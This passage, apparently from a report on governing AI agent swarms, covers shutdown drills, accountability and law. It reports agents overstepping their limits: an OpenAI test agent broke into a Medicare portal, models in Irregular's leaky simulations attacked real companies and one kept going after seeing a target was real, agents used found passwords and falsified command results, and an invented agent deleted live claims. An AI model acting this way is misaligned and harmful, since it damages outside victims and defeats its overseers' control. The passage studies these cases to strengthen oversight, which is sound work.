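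The insurer should therefore rehearse the complete stop before the migration weekend, with all 200 agents working on copies of files that nobody needs. A smaller rehearsal would not be enough, because software that stops ten agents cleanly may miss some of 200. At 9 cents a step, ten steps for each agent would cost about $180. The rehearsal is also a run, so it needs its own authorisation.

1. The security team tells one agent to attempt a forbidden but harmless action, such as connecting to an outside address that the insurer controls. Only the team and the authoriser know when this will happen, and it should be at night.
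2. The team records when the alert appears, when somebody answers it, when that person decides to stop the run, and when the last agent takes its last step.
3. It repeats the test with the automatic stop switched off, to see whether staff still end the run themselves.
4. It repeats the test again with the first person on call under instructions not to answer. The page should pass to the next person, and the software should pause the run after ten minutes.
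5. After each stop, the platform team checks the machines for surviving agents, tries an old credential and confirms that the orchestrator cannot launch replacements.
6. The operator then tries to restart the whole run without approval. The system should refuse.

The insurer has to set the passing times beforehand, or staff will be tempted to accept whatever times they achieve. It might allow five minutes from the alert to a person's answer, and two minutes from the decision to the last agent's final step. An average stopping time would hide the most important failure, a single agent that keeps working after the others have stopped.

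The staff who will work the migration weekend should be on duty that night. If they miss a time limit, the insurer can fix the cause and repeat the drill for about another $180. If the insurer has not passed the drill by Friday afternoon, the head of operational risk should withdraw permission to launch.

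## Who answers for what the agents did

Suppose the hypothetical insurer passes its drill and launches the run, and early on Sunday morning an agent deletes 4,000 live claims. Both the agent that issued the command and anyone who left it a way into the live database caused the loss. The insurer's own rules determine who is accountable. That person must explain the loss to the board and put it right, and may lose a bonus or a job over it. Liability for compensation or a penalty depends on the law.

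Causal responsibility, accountability and legal liability can fall on different parties. If an employee left a password for the live database in the code repository, he helped to cause the loss. The head of claims software is accountable for it because she owns the run. Customers whose payments arrive late would normally claim against the company, not against either of them.

### Arguments against naming one person

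Some philosophers doubt that anyone can fairly answer for what a learning machine does. Andreas Matthias made the case in *The responsibility gap* (2004). In outline:

1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for a machine's behaviour only if she can predict and control it well enough.
2. A machine that learns acts on patterns that nobody wrote down, so neither its maker nor its user can fully predict or control it.
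3. For some of the harm that such machines do, it is therefore unfair to hold anyone responsible.

The second step describes the insurer's agents well. Nobody at the insurer or the model developer wrote a rule instructing an agent to delete the claims. The first step is weaker, because people often answer for risks they chose to take, even when they could not control the outcome. The insurer's risk record listed about an 18% chance of at least one serious act outside the limits, based on an assumed error rate. The head of claims software had that figure when she asked for the run. She could not have predicted this deletion, but she could have asked for fewer agents or insisted on moving the live database where they could not access it.

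Naming an owner therefore closes the responsibility gap for the decision to run the swarm, but not for every act within it. If an agent did something that no test or published incident had suggested, blaming the owner would be unfair, as Matthias argues. But the number of such acts is shrinking. Since the attack on Hugging Face, for example, no deployer can claim to be surprised when agents use passwords they find.

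In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described a different difficulty, the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result, even when everyone could have foreseen it. At the insurer, an engineer reviewed the request, a database administrator set up the accounts, the security team checked them and an operator launched the agents. Each could truthfully say that the loss would not have happened if somebody else had been more careful. Naming an owner settles who must collect the explanations but not whose mistake it was, and it may encourage the others to take less care. The insurer's list of controls is more useful here because it gives every control a maintainer.

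People can also blame someone who barely controlled the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such a person to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The human nearest the system takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it. Her cases include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. After both, public attention focused more on the errors of the operators and pilots than on the automated systems they were struggling to understand.

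Naming an owner does not prevent this, and can make it worse if managers choose the owner with blame in mind. At the insurer, the people most at risk are the night-shift operator and a reviewer who has ten seconds for each request.

### When naming an owner is fair

It is fair to make someone answer for a run if she knew what it might do, could have refused it and could have stopped it. The same conditions show what other staff can fairly answer for. With the insurer's invented rules, the result is:

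| Person | Knowledge | Power to refuse | Power to stop | Fairly answers for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of claims software (accountable owner) | Risk record, pilot results, alerts | Can withdraw her request | Whole run | Using a swarm, and the result |
| Head of operational risk (authoriser) | Risk record and independent review | Can reject the run | Whole run | The approval, its conditions and any restart |
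| Operator on shift | Alerts and the state of the agents | Cannot reject an approved run | Any agent or the whole run | The response to alerts on that shift |
| Claims specialist | The request in front of her | Can refuse a single change | None | Changes she had time to examine |
| Database administrator | The accounts he set up | Can refuse an unsafe account | None | Who can open each database |

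People may be unable to use the powers they formally hold. If the head of claims software would lose her job for withdrawing the request, the manager who put her in that position should answer for the run as well. An auditor can check whether anyone in her position has refused before and what happened to them.

The knowledge condition also seems to reward an owner who avoids finding things out. The remedy is to treat her as knowing whatever she could have learned with reasonable effort. An owner who never asked for the pilot results should answer for the run as if she had read them.

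The Australian Signals Directorate's *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks* tells organisations to appoint a named executive who is accountable for the risks from their own use of AI and from attackers who use it. This is sensible advice for the whole organisation. The executive cannot know the details of every weekend run, but can make sure that each run has an owner who does.

### Whether agents need new management

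In 2025, MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG asked an international panel of AI experts whether they agreed that "holding agentic AI accountable for its decisions and actions requires new management approaches." The Review's *Agentic AI at Scale* reports that 69% of the panel agreed or strongly agreed, while 25% disagreed.

The majority's best argument is that agents need explicit limits, whereas the limits on human employees rest largely on the judgement of the employee and the manager. Jai Ganesh of Harman International points out that an agent's limits must cover what it may decide, which data it may use and when it must refer a matter to a person. Others in the majority stress speed, including Shelley McKinley, the chief legal officer of GitHub, who argues that companies did not build today's workflows for the pace and scale of AI and will have to redesign them so that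 people can trace decisions and intervene.

Ben Dias, chief AI scientist at IAG, counters that managers have always delegated to people whose decisions they cannot fully predict, and have stayed accountable by setting boundaries and watching outcomes. Amit Shah of Instalily.ai suspects that calls for new governance models are often a way to avoid naming who is responsible, which he writes is where true governance starts.

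Dias's comparison helps explain the manager's duty but is less useful for understanding the agents. The risk of losing a job may deter an employee from breaking a rule, but it doesn't deter an agent. Agents are also more likely than employees to make the same mistake 200 times in the same minute. A manager who supervised a swarm as she supervises a department would miss both differences. Shah is right that the insurer must first name someone who is accountable, but the head of claims software could do little to control the agents unless the insurer also gave her alerts, a tested way to stop the run and a budget cap.

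The two sides are closer than they look from the percentages. Several panellists in the majority and Steven Vosloo of UNICEF, who is in the minority, all say that AI cannot bear responsibility. The two sides disagree mainly about how much has to change for people to bear it properly. The percentages come from an invited panel, so they do not show what managers in general think. The organisers did survey executives that spring and received 1,221 responses, but that survey was about how far their organisations were addressing responsible AI.

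### What the law already settles

Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, which the legislature passed as AB 316, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that a claimant blames for harm. According to the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, such a defendant may not argue "that the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". In California, neither the insurer nor the model developer could defend itself by saying that the agent had acted on its own.

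The law is narrower than it may sound, as the law firm Baker Botts also notes, because it removes a defence without giving anyone a new right to compensation. The claimant still needs a legal ground. The California Legislature's analysis of the bill cites one such ground, the state's existing rule that people answer for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Defendants may still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it, and the fault of "any other person or entity".

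The exception for foreseeability leaves room for part of Matthias's argument. A company cannot defend itself by saying that its agent acted autonomously, but it can argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. The strength of that defence will depend on the records. An insurer would struggle to call a breach of its agents' limits unforeseeable if its own risk form had listed the possibility. Some companies might therefore be tempted to keep vaguer forms, although a court could treat the failure to assess an obvious risk as careless in itself.

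Courts elsewhere have held companies responsible for what their automated systems did without a special statute. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, so its decisions do not bind other courts.

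In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a US federal appeals court held State Farm to an insurance policy that its computer had reinstated by mistake after the driver had an accident. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal held that an exchange broke its contract by cancelling cryptocurrency trades that software had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide what one party had known about the mistake, the judges looked at what the programmer knew, because the program did only what he had written.

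That reasoning does not carry over easily to an agent whose behaviour nobody programmed. All three cases also concern contracts or advice to a customer, whereas an agent that breaks into a stranger's computer has no agreement with the victim. It is settled that a company cannot blame its software as if it were a separate person. We can still only predict how courts will judge the care that a deployer owes when it runs 200 agents, and how they will divide a loss between the deployer and the model developer.

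Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers of high-risk AI to follow the provider's instructions, assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and keep any automatic logs they control for at least six months. If they identify a serious incident, they must immediately inform the provider and then the authorities. The authority requirement partly guards against moral crumple zones, because a reviewer who cannot refuse anything would not satisfy it.

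These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Even then, they would probably not cover the insurer's migration, because the list includes AI that sets prices for life and health insurance but not AI that rewrites software.

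### The Medicare files

The first hack of its kind in Australia shows that causing harm, being accountable for it and being liable for it do not always go together. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the hack from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November 2026. During an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent that lacked the usual safeguards of its public models to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, the agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public files.

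| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the break-in by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, inform the Australian Signals Directorate and take the portal offline | 88 |
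| 17 September | The responsible minister's advisers receive a briefing | 90 |
| 19 September | The offices of the Prime Minister and other ministers learn of it, as does the AI Safety Institute | 92 |

Some accounts date the break-in to 18 June, the date in California at the time. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the incident publicly in late September.

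ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the 29 days between discovery and notice to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI emailed the notice to an address for security tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. The government caused the later delays. Services Australia rated the impact as "low", and a briefing for the minister stated that the breach had no regulatory implications. The agency's chief information security officer also planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement.

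A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, in Sydney on 6 October. He began with an apology, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He said the company had wanted to learn more of the facts before it contacted anyone. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he added that staff had thought of the break-in as a technical matter and looked for technical counterparts. OpenAI now notifies the affected party at once, even if it does not fully understand what happened. He said it had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours.

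Kwon also accepted that Services Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. By then OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of security incidents involving its agents. Victims of such incidents may therefore depend on the deployer's records to learn about them.

Albanese announced on 10 November that the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review. It plans to create an AI safety regulator and introduce a bill in 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendations, under which the government would "consider" mandatory reporting within a time limit and explore legal protection for companies that report incidents and near misses. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations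 on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations do not set a start date or create a duty to report. According to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify, and both would welcome a legal requirement.

Such a requirement would have solved only part of the problem. If the time limit had started when OpenAI found the break-in, immediate notice would have saved 29 of the 83 days. OpenAI did not know about the break-in for the other 54 days, and it found out only because the attack on Hugging Face had led it to review its old runs. A duty to report also gives companies a reason not to look for break-ins. The proposed protection for companies that report promptly would weaken that incentive, but a duty to keep and search the records would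 address it more directly.

The review also suggested a new criminal offence that, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, would cover a company that developed a harmful model without taking reasonable precautions. Prosecutors would not need to find an employee who intended a break-in. As worded, however, the offence is aimed at developers. OpenAI was both developer and deployer in June, but the offence might not apply to an insurer that gave someone else's model a dangerous set of permissions.

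Nobody has yet faced legal consequences. The federal police told the inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. According to the same report, the agent broke no current law. That is a prediction about how a court would rule, and Australian law does prohibit computer intrusion.

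The agent caused the break-in and Kwon answered for the company, but no one has been held liable. Kwon could explain why the notice was late, but accountability for the run itself would require naming whoever approved a test with internet access and reduced safeguards, and establishing what that person knew at the time.

### Tests that a contractor ran

Dividing the blame is harder when one company develops the model and another sets up the run. Irregular, an Israeli security company, builds simulated networks in which developers can test how well their models hack. In 2026 some of these simulations had internet access they were not supposed to have, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real systems.

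The simulated target in one scenario had the same name as a real company. Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) describes how Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and reached a database with several hundred rows. In each run, the model found evidence that the system was real but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. A third Anthropic model scanned about 9,000 machines and broke into one company. According to Mondaq's *Capture The Flag, Capture The Company Data*, it then identified the target as real and stopped.

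Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, according to Martin's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (2026). Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, used the same word in November. In Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*, he says that staff did not set up isolation measures as intended because of human error and time pressure, and that the models did not subvert any safeguards. The publication Effort, quoted in AzerNEWS's *Israeli cyber firm blamed for AI hacking breaches*, concludes that Anthropic and Irregular "bear all of the responsibility".

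Lahav's explanation covers how the models reached the internet, but not what they did once there was evidence that a target was real. One model stopped, and another continued in all four runs. Their situations differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the open connection was not the only factor. Irregular should answer for the isolation, which it had built, and the developers for how their models behaved, because only they could have trained them differently.

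The developers also share the blame for the connection. Anyone could have tested the isolation before launch by trying to open an outside website from inside the simulation. A company can have a contractor set up a run, but it still has to check that the conditions on which it approved the run are met. If a victim sued in California, neither the developer nor the contractor could defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously, though each could argue that the other was at fault.

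Hiring a contractor also complicated disclosure. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told all four developers in late July, but they informed the public separately, with Google last. When Martin asked in early August whether other clients had the same problem, Irregular declined to say, although by its own later account it had already told Google. Client confidentiality might explain the refusal, but the refusal left the public with incomplete information for weeks.

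Irregular maintains there was only one issue. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, accused Irregular of using ambiguous language to make several break-ins sound like a single incident. Both numbers can be correct, since one faulty configuration can harm several organisations. An incident report should therefore give the number of faults and the number of victims separately.

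A deployer can settle much of this in the contract. HSF Kramer (2026) advises companies to reconsider the terms on liability, indemnities (promises to cover another party's losses), security standards and notification in their software supplier agreements. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* asks whether a contractor that discovers three months later that it set up a test wrongly could tell a customer whether that customer's runs were affected, a question few buyers have considered. The contract should also state who informs the victims, since two of the affected organisations that Anthropic reached had noticed nothing until it told them.

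### Records that lead from an act to a person

An investigator usually starts with the damage and works backwards. The commentary in SC Media lists what she would want to know months later: which version ran, with which configuration, who approved it and what had changed. For a swarm she also has to find out which agent acted and where its authority came from. The insurer would need at least these records:

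| Record | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Log of the damaged system | What happened, when, and through which account? |
| Network log | Which machine made the connection? |
| Registry of agents | Which agent was running on that machine? |
| Log of the agent's actions and messages | What did it do beforehand, and had another agent asked for it? |
| Grant chain | Who or what gave the agent its authority? |
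| Log of human decisions | Who approved an action or dismissed an alert, and what could that person see? |
| Launch configuration, with the results of the final checks | Did the run match what the authoriser had approved? |
| Authorisation and risk record | Who accepted the risk, and what did that person know? |

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommends logging agents' actions and their outcomes. Investigators can match logs from different systems only if the systems' clocks agree. An agent's written reasoning can help explain an action but should not be the only evidence, since agents in OpenAI's July tests sometimes falsified command results.

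In the invented case of the 4,000 deleted claims, an investigator might start with the live database's log, which shows that the deletion came at 02:40 through an account for a nightly batch program unrelated to the migration. If the insurer had kept only this log, the investigator could trace the deletion no further than that program, which had run without trouble for years. The network log shows that the connection came from a machine in the migration cluster, and the registry shows that agent 137 was using that machine at the time.

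The agent's action log then shows that eight minutes earlier the agent had opened an old configuration file containing the batch program's password. The network block had let the connection through because the live and test databases shared a server. The agent had mistaken the live claims for leftover test data and cleared them to repeat a failed test. No other agent had asked for this, and no alert had reached the operator.

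The grant chain leads from agent 137 to the orchestrator, the operator and finally the head of operational risk. None of them had given the agent access to live claims, so the investigator also has to trace the password. The repository's history shows that an engineer had saved it there six years earlier. The final checks show that the security team had logged in with an agent's own account on Friday and confirmed that it could not open the live database. The team had not searched the repository for other passwords.

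These findings support a reasonably fair division of responsibility. The head of claims software explains the loss to the board and pays for the repair from her budget. The security team answers for a check that was too narrow, and the head of operational risk answers for accepting it as proof. The operator did nothing wrong. The engineer made a mistake, but he could not have expected 200 agents to read the file six years later. Dismissing him would make him a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for the failure of a system he had little control over. The insurer remains liable to any customer with a valid claim. Whether it can recover money from the model developer depends largely on the supply contract.

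The insurer controls all its agents, so it can keep all these records itself. A deployer whose agents deal with those of other organisations has to obtain some of the records by contract because, as Reid and colleagues observe, it can no longer apply the available controls itself.

### Telling the people affected

If the insurer operates in the EU, it already has a legal duty to report personal data breaches, whether or not AI was involved. The General Data Protection Regulation counts the accidental destruction of personal data as a breach. The insurer must notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If the risk to people is high, the insurer must tell them too. UK law has kept the same time limit.

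The regulation lets a company send the facts in stages if it does not have them all at once. OpenAI reached the same conclusion only after its experience in Australia. If the insurer restores all 4,000 claims from a backup within an hour, it may not have to notify anyone, but it must still document what happened and why it judged the risk to be low.

The insurer should decide before launch who sends a notice, because the accountable owner has an interest in waiting until the news looks better. The head of operational risk could have that duty and send the first message within 24 hours, even if the cause is still unknown. The recipients should include the data protection authority, the affected customers, the model developer and any outside organisation that an agent has reached. For each outside organisation, the insurer should find one named contact in management and another in the security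 team, and telephone if neither confirms receipt.
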